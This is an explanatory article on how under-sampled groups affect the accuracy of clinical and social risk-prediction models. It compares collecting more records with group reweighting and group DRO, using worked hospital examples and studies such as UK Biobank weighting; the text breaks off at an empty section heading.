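# Under-sampled groups in risk prediction: collecting more data or reweighting the data at hand

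## What does it mean for a group to be under-sampled?

A risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, such as a patient dying in hospital, a borrower defaulting or a defendant committing another offence. Developers build it from training data, a table of past cases that records each person's characteristics and what happened. A group is under-sampled when it makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the people on whom the model will be used. The usual worry is that the model will then make worse predictions for that group. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether to fix it by collecting more records or by making better use of existing ones.

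A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which of its patients will develop a serious illness within a year. Group A makes up 70% of its patients and group B 30%. The training data contain 10,000 records, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Group B's population share, its fraction of the people the model will serve, is 30%, while its allocation, its fraction of the training records, is 10%. A random sample of 10,000 patients would have included about 3,000 from group B.

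### From records to a risk score

Each record pairs a set of predictors, such as age and blood pressure, with an outcome, coded as 1 if the person fell ill and 0 if not. To train a model, developers choose a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the actual outcome. Under the logarithmic loss, a common choice, a predicted risk of 90% for a patient who fell ill gives a loss of 0.11, while a predicted risk of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, searches for the candidate model with the lowest average loss on the training records, counting each record once.

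Nothing in that procedure mentions groups, but the average splits by group all the same. For the hospital it is

average loss = 0.9 × (average loss in group A) + 0.1 × (average loss in group B).

Among the hospital's actual patients, the two weights would be 0.7 and 0.3. So ordinary training minimises a different quantity from the one the hospital cares about. Whether this does any harm depends on whether a single model can fit both groups well.

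### From a score to a decision

Before a hospital can base decisions on a predicted probability, somebody has to choose a threshold, the level of risk at or above which the hospital acts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which follows from judging that advanced surgery on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as advanced surgery on a benign one does harm. At a risk of p, the expected benefit is then 9p and the expected harm is 1 − p, and the two are equal at p = 0.1. In general, a threshold of t fits a ratio of harm to benefit of t/(1 − t).

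Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A clinician who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a clinician who uses 40% accepts only three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical score, because such a score includes an assumption about the relative harm of each kind of error that doctors would seldom accept.

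### Four error measures

In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX with a 10% threshold gave these results:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Estimated risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

The false negative rate is the fraction of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 20 of 434, or 4.6%. Its complement, 95.4%, is the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the fraction of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Both rates depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer women with benign tumours would have an unnecessary operation, but the model would miss more cancers.

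The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. It does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUC reflects only the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then cross the 10% threshold.

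Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers and there were 434, or 23% more. A threshold that doctors derive from the consequences of each kind of error makes sense only if the probabilities are roughly right, so a model can rank patients very well and still lead doctors to choose the wrong operation for some of them.

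Each of these measures can look fine overall and poor for one group. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients in each group fall ill (the group's base rate), and that the predicted risks average 11.3% in group A and 7% in group B. The predictions then average 10% over all patients, which is correct, but they understate group B's risk by almost a third. Error rates have the same weakness, and the overall rate can also be wrong if the test data has a different mix of groups from the patients. If the model misses 10% of the cases in group A and 30% in group B, the false negative rate among the hospital's patients is 16%. If the hospital tests the model on a sample of its own records, where group A outnumbers group B nine to one, it will find a rate of 12%.

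That slice also has too few cases of illness in group B to estimate the group's false negative rate precisely. A tenth of the records includes 100 people from group B, about ten of whom fell ill, so one more missed case raises the rate by about ten percentage points.

### Three faults that look alike

People often say a group is "badly represented" without saying what is wrong with the data. *Fares on fairness* (Schenk, Kern and Buskirk, 2025) separates errors of representation, which concern who is in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern what the data record about them. Errors of representation need to be divided further, because a group can have too few records or the wrong ones.

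**Scarce records.** Suppose the clinics that treat most of group B joined the hospital's record system late, and the 1,000 records are otherwise a random draw from group B's patients. Among people with the same predictors, illness is then as frequent in the records as in group B as a whole, apart from chance. Estimates from 1,000 records are less precise than estimates from 3,000, but they are not systematically too high or too low. A group can be scarce even in a perfect random sample. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, give the example of pregnant patients, who may be 5% of the adults a medical model is meant for. They would then make up about 5% of the sample, which may still be too few to learn from.

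**Selectively missing records.** Suppose people in group B who fall ill are half as likely to be recorded as those who stay well, perhaps because they go elsewhere for treatment. If 200 of 1,000 people in group B with identical predictors fall ill, the records will hold 100 ill people for every 800 well ones, and a 20% risk will appear as 11%. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, call this differential sampling bias, meaning that within a group, the distribution of the outcome given the predictors differs between the sample and the population. Their formal version multiplies the odds of the outcome by a constant, here one half. They add in a footnote that the bias is absent if a group is merely under-sampled and the relation between predictors and outcome stays the same.

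That footnote separates selective gaps from scarcity. A group can make up its full 30% of the records and still have selective gaps. A gap that depends only on a recorded predictor does not distort the risk at each value of that predictor. For example, if the hospital has lost the files of many older patients in group B, but age is among the predictors and the loss had nothing else to do with illness, the risk at each age remains correct. The troublesome gaps often come from past decisions, as when a lender knows the repayment history only of the applicants it accepted.

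**Mismeasured records.** Even when everyone in a group is in the data, their records can be wrong or incomplete. If 200 of a group's 1,000 members are ill but doctors diagnose only half of them, the apparent risk is 10% instead of 20%. This systematic error in the recorded outcome is called label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of its sources: underdiagnosis among patients with poor access to care, and arrest records from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Records can also lack important variables. If doctors seldom order an informative blood test for group B, patients with quite different risks have identical records, and a model can do no better than assign them all their average risk. Statisticians use the term noise for error that no model can remove with the variables available.

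Only scarce records and selectively missing records are sampling bias. This distinction is harder to see in actual data than in definitions. Selectively missing records made a 20% risk look like 11%, and underdiagnosis made it look like 10%. Testing on more records from the same source would not reveal either problem, because the test outcomes would have the same flaw as the training outcomes. To tell the faults apart, someone has to know how the records were produced.

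Whether a group is under-sampled sometimes depends on how the analyst builds the table. Police in American cities have arrested Black people for marijuana possession far more often than white people, despite similar rates of use. Ravishankar and colleagues treat this as a sampling problem, because their New York data contain only people officers chose to stop. Ceccon and colleagues treat biased arrest data as a labelling problem. Both are right about their own case, because a table of stops omits the people nobody stopped, while a table of all residents includes them but records unobserved offences as no offence.

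### Why the faults need separate names

Ceccon and colleagues put scarce records and wrong labels side by side. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use, covering income, employment, credit, crime, skin conditions and chest X-rays. In one set of runs they deleted part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data at random. In another they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data alone, repeated each run ten times, and measured the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. Some of the results:

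| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Group removed entirely | 20% of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (men, women) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays (men, women) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| German credit (over 25, 25 and under) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS reoffending (white, Black) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

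In the income data, flipping a fifth of the positive labels did as much damage as deleting every woman. Partial deletion did very little. Deleting 80% of the group, more than the two thirds that group B has lost in the hospital's data, moved no gap in any dataset by more than 0.03. In the COMPAS row, which concerns a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, the true positive rate falls for both groups. This is probably because the other variables reveal race only weakly, so a model without race among its inputs cannot confine the effect of the false labels to one group.

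Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation. That seems fair for these datasets, but the finding concerns differences in one error rate, in groups for which a rule fitted to other people apparently worked nearly as well. A hospital where the illness presents differently in group B cannot assume the same. The deletions in the experiment were also random, so it did not test selective gaps in the data.

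### Share and number

Scarcity itself has two sides, the share of the records that a group holds and their number. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, give each side a definition, refining a proposal that dates from 2023. They start from the gap between two groups in some error measure, such as the false negative rate, and average the predictions over many training samples so that the luck of a single draw does not matter. Applied to the hospital, their definitions read:

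sample size bias = (gap with 10,000 records, mixed 70:30) − (gap with unlimited records, mixed 70:30)

underrepresentation bias = (gap with 10,000 records, mixed 90:10) − (gap with 10,000 records, mixed 70:30)

Adding the two lines cancels the middle term and leaves the difference between the hospital's current gap and the gap it would have with unlimited records in the right proportions. Since nobody has unlimited records, Zhioua and colleagues use the largest available training set instead.

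Whether a group is under-sampled does not determine how many records it has. If the hospital had 100,000 records in the same 90:10 mix, group B would still be under-sampled, but it would have 10,000 records, more than three times as many as in a fair sample of 10,000. If the hospital had 1,000 records in a 70:30 mix, group B would have only 300 records but would not be under-sampled.

Both definitions measure the shortage's effect on the gap rather than the shortage itself, so either bias can be zero or negative. When Zhioua and colleagues trained models on a version of the income data in which 90% of men and 10% of women had the favourable outcome, small training samples mostly produced smaller gaps than large samples did. A narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that the data are good. Because the definitions vary only the size and mix of the sample, they also don't cover records that are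 selectively missing.

### Three remedies

The hospital could collect more records from patients in group B. It could reweight the data it has, so that each record from group B counts for more in the average loss. Or it could train the model under a fairness constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups. For example, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and hence equal false negative rates, in groups A and B.

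## How does a shortage of records make a model less accurate for a group?

Whether any of these remedies works depends on what makes up a group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split that error into noise, bias and variance, and showed that the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. A shortage of records mainly increases variance, but it can also add bias when one model is used for groups that differ.

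### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine that the hospital could draw its 10,000 training records many times over, always in the same 90:10 mix, and train a model on each draw. Consider the patients in group B who share one set of predictors, and suppose that 20% of them fall ill. The models would disagree about these patients. Say their predictions average 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the error is the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted risk, its average is

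0.16 (noise) + 0.0025 (bias) + 0.01 (variance) = 0.1725.

The noise is 0.2 × 0.8, the error that would remain even if a model predicted exactly 20%, because some of these patients fall ill and others do not. The bias is (0.20 − 0.15)², the squared distance between the average prediction and the best one. Bias here does not mean prejudice or sampling bias. The variance is 0.10², which measures how much a prediction depends on which records the hospital drew.

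Averaging over everyone in a group gives the group's error as a sum of the same parts, so the gap between the groups is the absolute value of

(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B).

Chen and colleagues prove that false negative rates, false positive rates and overall error rates split in a similar way. For yes-or-no decisions, the reference point is the majority vote of the models rather than their average. Where that vote differs from the best possible decision, variance is subtracted instead of added, because a model that departs from the vote makes the better decision.

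Differences in noise and variance can cancel out. If group A's outcomes are noisier by 0.02 and group B's shortage of records adds 0.02 of variance, the two groups have equal errors, even though more records could improve group B's predictions.

### What each remedy can reach

Extra records from group B lower the variance of predictions for that group, because predictions based on more records change less from one sample to the next. They don't reduce noise, which only new variables, such as the blood test that doctors seldom order for group B, can lower. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, such as one that lets the effect of blood pressure differ between groups, but flexibility usually raises variance.

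According to Chen and colleagues, most fairness methods add bias or variance to one group's predictions until the errors match. They state in Proposition 1 that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without either new variables or added error. Suppose noise is 0.12 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its errors are 0.12 and 0.15, a gap of 0.03. Under squared error, bias and variance can't be negative, so closing the gap means adding at least 0.03 of them to group A's error. Chen and colleagues think adding error makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure further variables.

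Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled records, but separating noise from bias requires knowing the best possible model. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) call dividing error into bias, variance and noise useful and intuitive, but say that finding the best possible model is often computationally impractical. Developers can partly get around this by comparing models. Noise does not depend on the model, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap between groups and variance does not account for the change, the simpler model was biased. Borza and colleagues found such a case in census income data. When they used more decision trees and let them grow deeper, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates shrank, and overall accuracy tended to improve.

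### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of training records, n. Chen and colleagues assume that each group's curve eventually takes the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ.

A model's error for a group has two parts. One shrinks as the group's records increase, and the other is a floor consisting of noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited records. The part that shrinks is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves it. Suppose group B has 1,000 records, a floor of 0.12 and a reducible error of 0.06. Its total error is 0.18 now, and would be 0.15 with 4,000 records and 0.135 with 16,000.

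If group A has the same curve and 9,000 records, its error is 0.14, so the whole gap of 0.04 comes from scarcity. Ten times as much data in the same 90:10 mix would reduce the gap to about 0.013, even though group B would still be under-sampled. (These curves count only a group's own records, whereas a two-term scaling law also counts everyone else's.)

A model also needs more records to learn about a group whose outcomes are noisier. For a model with a single predictor, Borza and colleagues derive an expected gap between groups A and B proportional to σ_A/√n_A − σ_B/√n_B, where σ measures how noisy a group's outcomes are and n is its number of records. A group with twice the σ needs four times as many records to bring this gap to zero. The formula describes only the part of the gap that more data can remove, because it leaves out the groups' error floors.

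Learning curves are hard to use as forecasts because, at realistic sample sizes, the term that shrinks with more data dominates the error, which makes the floor hard to estimate. The curves of two groups can also cross, so the gap between them can widen for a while as data accumulate. Forecasts also assume a smooth curve, with error falling by less and less as records are added. In *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves for tabular data, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14% of curves departed significantly from this shape, either because error rose at some point with more records or because returns did not steadily diminish. The share was 5% for logistic regression and 3% for random forests, which average many decision trees, but 28% for a simple neural network. These curves describe whole datasets, and curves for small groups within them may be rougher.

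### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three datasets, starting with census income data for 32,561 people. Among people who earned over $50,000, a random forest that did not use sex as a predictor missed 38.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. They extrapolated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

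The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and extrapolating to more data left the gap at about 8 points. Much of the gap is probably due to noise. By one method, the estimated unavoidable error rate was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Among high earners in managerial jobs, the model also missed 41% of women but only 16% of men, so Chen and colleagues suggested recording finer categories of managerial work.

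That experiment enlarged the dataset without changing its mix. When Borza and colleagues varied the mix of men and women at a fixed total, accuracy for each sex barely changed unless the mix was almost all men or almost all women. This agrees with what Ceccon and colleagues found when they deleted women's records. For the income data, at least, the number of records seems to matter more than each group's share.

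A logistic regression predicted death in hospital for 25,879 adults in intensive care in Boston, using clinical notes from their first 48 hours in the unit. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up about 3% of the total and White patients made up 71%. A mixed category called Other, about 15% of the total, had the highest error, so scarcity alone did not determine accuracy. Mortality does not fully explain the differences either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors. More training data lowered error in all five groups and narrowed some of the gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and more records did not reliably help.

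The book reviews gave the most optimistic but least convincing result. The supplement to *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* describes 13,244 online reviews, 18% of them about books by women. A random forest predicted each review's rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, from its text. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves leveled off at almost equal errors, 0.0011 and 0.0013, so Chen and colleagues inferred that noise played no part and that more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap. But errors that low imply that unlimited data would allow nearly perfect predictions of a rating from a review's text, which is hard to believe.

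They then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. With linear regression, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. However, the full dataset already contained that many reviews of women's books. This experiment differed in using far fewer reviews of men's books and, apparently, a different kind of model. It is therefore better evidence about the effect of a group's share of the records than about the value of collecting more records.

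### Why a pooled model follows the majority

Suppose a symptom means a 30% risk of illness in group A and a 60% risk in group B, and is equally common in both. If no predictor distinguishes the groups, the model has to give everyone with the symptom the same risk. Ordinary training settles on the average in the records:

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%.

The 33% estimate is 3 points too high for group A and 27 points too low for group B. A million records in the same mix would give 33% again, so the error is bias, not variance. With records in the patients' true 70:30 mix, the estimate would be 39%, still 21 points too low for group B. Under-sampling causes only 6 of the 27 points of error for group B, and the rest comes from using one estimate for both groups.

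According to Borza and colleagues, the Framingham Risk Score, a widely used tool for predicting heart disease, predicted poorly for people who were not white. Its developers had derived it from an American study that began in 1948 with almost exclusively white participants. When researchers re-estimated the weights of the same risk factors on racially diverse data, accuracy became comparable across groups. The model did not need new variables, so noise was not the main problem.

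Letting the model treat groups differently removes this bias, but group B's predictions then depend more on group B's own records. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models for each group had higher error in both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, planned a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care, using the characteristics of 20,413 real patients. Without ethnicity as a predictor, a standard formula gave a minimum sample size of 511 patients, and the 95% intervals around individual risks would average 17 percentage points wide for both White and Asian patients. With ethnicity included, the formula gave 795 patients, of whom only about 20 would be Asian. The intervals would then average 13 points for White patients,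 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. Using all 20,413 patients largely removes this concern.

The equal widths in the first version measure only variance. A model can be equally precise for two groups and still be wrong about one of them, as with the 33% above.

### Why the damage can stay hidden

In the 795-patient version of the kidney model, the interval averages 17 points wide over all patients but is 35 points wide for Asian patients, so the overall average is a poor guide to the width for that group. Reporting results by group avoids this problem but relies on the group's few test records.

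If m people in a group's test data have the outcome and the model misses a fraction p of them, the 95% margin of error on the false negative rate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m). With 40 such people and a rate of 30%, the margin is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 44%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 people with the outcome. At a base rate of 10%, that means about 3,200 test patients from group B, more than three times the number of group B patients in all the hospital's records. Extra test data from group A would hardly improve the estimate of the gap between the two groups' rates, since nearly all the uncertainty in it comes from group B.

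The same formula applied to Chen and colleagues' intensive-care patients, with a quarter of each group in the test data, gives:

| Group | Patients | Hospital mortality | Deaths in test data | Margin on a 30% false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 616 | ±4 points |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 173 | ±7 points |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 63 | ±11 points |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 21 | ±20 points |
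| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21 | ±20 points |

Even the margin is rough for the last two groups, because the formula works poorly with so few deaths. Small groups also tend to rank highest or lowest by chance.

Recent studies often have too few records from a group to measure a model's accuracy for that group precisely. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), Hispanic and Latino patients had the lowest AUC, 0.82, but the 95% interval was 0.15 wide and contained the estimate for every other ethnic group. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports results for the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, the true positive rate was 33% (seven of 21 cancers) with one method of filling in missing data and 14% (three of 21) with another.

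Checking many groups on many measures also produces false alarms. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) reports 112 tests of whether the calibration of heart-transplant mortality models differed by sex or ethnicity. Three gave a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the five or six expected by chance alone. In one of the three, a model's calibration slope was 0.40 for Black recipients and 0.83 for White recipients. A slope below the ideal of 1 means that predictions are too extreme, so this difference would be serious if it were real.

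Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for poorly served groups without naming them in advance. They repeatedly split patients on whichever characteristic best separates good predictions from bad ones. This can uncover combinations, such as older women with low blood pressure, that a table by ethnicity would not show. Because these groups can be very small, Neher and Wolfson advise checking whether a pattern remains when the smallest ones are left out.

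### What recent gaps do and do not reveal

Some gaps in accuracy between groups are too large for chance to explain. *Evaluation of machine learning models for early prediction of gestational diabetes* reported an average AUC of 0.84 for Caucasian patients and between 0.75 and 0.78 for Black African, Asian and Southeast Asian patients. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays had a true positive rate of 75% for White patients and 43% for Asian patients. Its results for Black patients, from 107 examinations, were inconclusive on every measure. By contrast, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups in either of two validation datasets.

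A model sometimes scores higher on the smaller group. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model of persistent opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up under 5% of the sample, yet the AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. The Black patients' predicted risks varied more, and a model can rank people more easily when their risks are further apart. When the researchers compared them with White patients who had similar characteristics, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because matching discarded most of the White patients. A high AUC in a small group may therefore reflect the mix of patients in that group more than how well the model works for them.

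A gap in accuracy between groups may not come from a shortage of records, even if the gap is measured precisely. When a group's base rate is lower, fewer of its members tend to score above a common threshold, so even a well-calibrated model can miss more of the group's cases. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained and tested models on 376,211 emergency visits, in which doctors had admitted White patients 43% of the time and Hispanic patients 25%. Adding race as a predictor raised the average predicted probability of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The training data included almost 22,000 visits by Hispanic patients, so a shortage of records is an unlikely explanation. The models predicted doctors' decisions rather than illness,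 so if doctors admitted Hispanic patients less readily than equally ill White patients, more records would only make the models reproduce that practice more precisely.

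## What does reweighting do, and when does it harm the group it is meant to help?

The hospital has 1,000 records from group B, where a fair sample of the same size would have about 3,000. Reweighting is meant to make up the difference by changing how much each existing record counts in training. The name covers two different methods. Group weighting makes every record from an under-sampled group count for more, whatever the person's outcome. Outcome-balancing weights, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, depend on the outcome as well as the group, and they can make the records of ill people in a small group count for less.

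### Group weighting

Each record gets the weight

weight = population share of its group / allocation of its group.

For the hospital, this is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for group B and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for group A. Group B's 1,000 records then count as 3,000, and group A's 9,000 count as 7,000. The weighted average loss is

0.9 × 0.78 × (average loss in group A) + 0.1 × 3 × (average loss in group B)
= 0.7 × (average loss in group A) + 0.3 × (average loss in group B).

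Reweighting counts each group in proportion to its share of the hospital's actual patients. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) point out in *Representation Matters* that the weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of a model's loss in the population.

In the earlier example, a symptom meant a 30% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B. Group weighting moves the shared estimate from 33% to 39%, just as records in the right proportions would. The new estimate is closer to group B's risk but further from group A's. If the model can give each group its own estimate, the weights make no difference. Counting every group B record three times does not change the fraction of the group who fell ill, so the estimates are 30% and 60% with or without weights.

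Group weighting cannot correct for selective gaps in a group's data, because it gives every record in the group the same extra weight. If such a gap makes a 20% risk in group B appear as 11%, tripling the weight of all the group's records leaves it at 11%.

### What the weights cost

A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average of the same number of records. Suppose that losses have the same variance, s², in both groups. An ordinary average of n records has variance s²/n. In a weighted average, each record contributes variance in proportion to the square of its weight, so the total is

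s² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the hospital, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 9,000 × 0.605 + 1,000 × 9, or about 14,400. The effective sample size is therefore about 6,900. The loss grows quickly as group B's allocation shrinks:

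| Group B's records out of 10,000 | Weight in group B | Weight in group A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 9,400 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.78 | 6,900 |
| 500 | 6 | 0.74 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.71 | 1,050 |

In the last row, each of 100 people stands in for 30, and a few unusual patients can pull the whole model towards them.

These figures describe the average over all patients. The records within group B all have equal weights, so the hospital still has 1,000 records for studying group B alone. Its estimate of the group's false negative rate is exactly as uncertain as it was before weighting.

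Weighting can make predictions for group B worse. Suppose the symptom means a 30% risk in both groups and 1,000 people in the records have it, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Ordinary training estimates the risk with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Group weighting raises the standard error to 1.7 points without reducing bias, because there is none when the groups have the same risk. With this many records, however, a difference of about two points between the groups' true risks is enough for the reduction in bias to outweigh the extra variance in group B's estimate.

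Rolf and colleagues tried group weighting on several datasets while varying the mix of groups. With random forests, it had little effect on predictions of income or of who would complete an online course. With logistic regression, it increased the error in predicting book ratings. It helped in two image-recognition tasks, mostly when one group was nearly absent from the training data. They also proved that a better mix of records could usually give a lower-variance estimate of the same average.

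### UK Biobank

Weights can correct some selective gaps in records if outside data show how likely different people were to be included. UK Biobank, a large health database, has such a gap. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. The volunteers were healthier and better off than the people who did not take part. Only 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the population eligible for an invitation.

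To correct for this, *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) combines the records of 491,268 participants with a census sample of 687,491 people from the same areas and age range, then models the probability of taking part using age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, health, housing and region. Each participant's weight is inversely proportional to that probability, so someone half as likely to volunteer counts twice as much. Group weighting is the special case in which the probability depends only on the group.

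The weights raised the share reporting poor health from 4.4% to 8.5% and lowered the share who owned their homes from 90% to 75%, close to the census figure of 74%. They also corrected relationships between variables. Without weights, participants born before 1950 appeared slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite, presumably because older people in poor health seldom volunteered. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no variables.

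That figure somewhat overstates how well weighting works, because the weights were built from the same variables the test examined. When van Alten and colleagues built the weights without either of the two variables in the relationship being tested, weighting removed about 69% of the bias. They also note that the census does not record some of the things that make people volunteer, such as personality.

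Weighting reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size to between 24% and 41% of the number of participants, depending on the analysis, with an average of 32%. Nearly half a million volunteers therefore provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000. The hospital's effective sample size is 69% of its actual one because it has only two weights, while UK Biobank's weights vary widely from person to person.

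Genetic studies have met the same trade-off. The separate set of UK Biobank weights in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* made many genetic effects larger or smaller but seldom changed their direction. Weighting also increased standard errors, which made new genetic variants harder to discover, although it did reveal new locations in the genome for 12 of 19 traits. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, which uses van Alten and colleagues' approach, reports mainly increases in effect size. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* presents weights for All of Us, an American cohort of volunteers.

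### Minimising the worst group's error

Group weighting aims at the best average over all patients. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, aims instead at the group with the highest error. It searches for the model that minimises

the larger of (average loss in group A) and (average loss in group B).

The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of whichever group currently has the higher loss. For many simple models, including logistic regression, this gives the same result as training with some fixed set of group weights. The program finds those weights from the losses rather than from the population shares.

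In the symptom example, with squared error, the 39% estimate gives an average loss of 0.22 in group A and 0.28 in group B. Group DRO raises the estimate to 50%, where the two losses are equal. Group weighting would give the same estimate if group B made up two thirds of the hospital's patients. The 50% estimate is 10 points too low for group B and 20 points too high for group A.

Group A gets the worse estimate because group B's outcomes are noisier. Even a perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.24 in group B and 0.21 in group A, and group DRO shifts the estimate towards group B to offset that extra noise. To correct this, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) compares groups by their excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for it. In the example, minimising the larger excess loss gives an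 estimate of 45%, which is 15 points off for each group.

Konti and colleagues grouped patients by the combination of medical tests they had had. In a dataset of 128,680 breast-imaging records, the groups ranged from 65 to 73,040 records, and the task was to predict which of four categories of breast density a patient had. They compared their method with a larger model that used weights inversely proportional to group size, so that every group counted equally. In its worst group, the weighted model had an average logarithmic loss of 3.69, against 1.05 for their method. Giving each category a probability of 25% would have produced a loss of 1.39. The weighted model still predicted the right category slightly more often in its worst group (64.5% against 62.2%), so its high loss came from extreme confidence in wrong predictions. The weights may not be the cause, since two other large models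 had the same problem.

Excess loss is harder to use for small groups because the lowest achievable loss must be estimated from the group's own records. In one experiment on 920 heart patients from four hospitals, the method did worse than simple weighting. Konti and colleagues think one likely reason is an unreliable estimate for the smallest hospitals. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the estimated lowest loss was 0.237, but allowing for uncertainty reduced it to 0.027.

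On ordinary hospital records, attempts to favour the worst-served group have had little success. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, sampling every group in equal numbers, selecting the model with the best result for its worst group, and five versions of group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The models predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two intensive-care databases. The alternatives rarely beat ordinary training for any group. In one exception, equal sampling improved the calibration of death predictions for Black patients, who made up about 4% of the Stanford sample.

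Pfohl and colleagues conclude that further improvement may require more records from the group, or new variables that reduce noise. But they used large datasets and flexible models, and they acknowledge that weighting might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or a more extreme shortage. Konti and colleagues ran a more recent test on 17,005 American adults. Group DRO modestly reduced the loss in the worst group, from 0.551 to 0.523, when it and the comparison model used only the variables available for everyone.

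### Why weights can stop mattering in large neural networks

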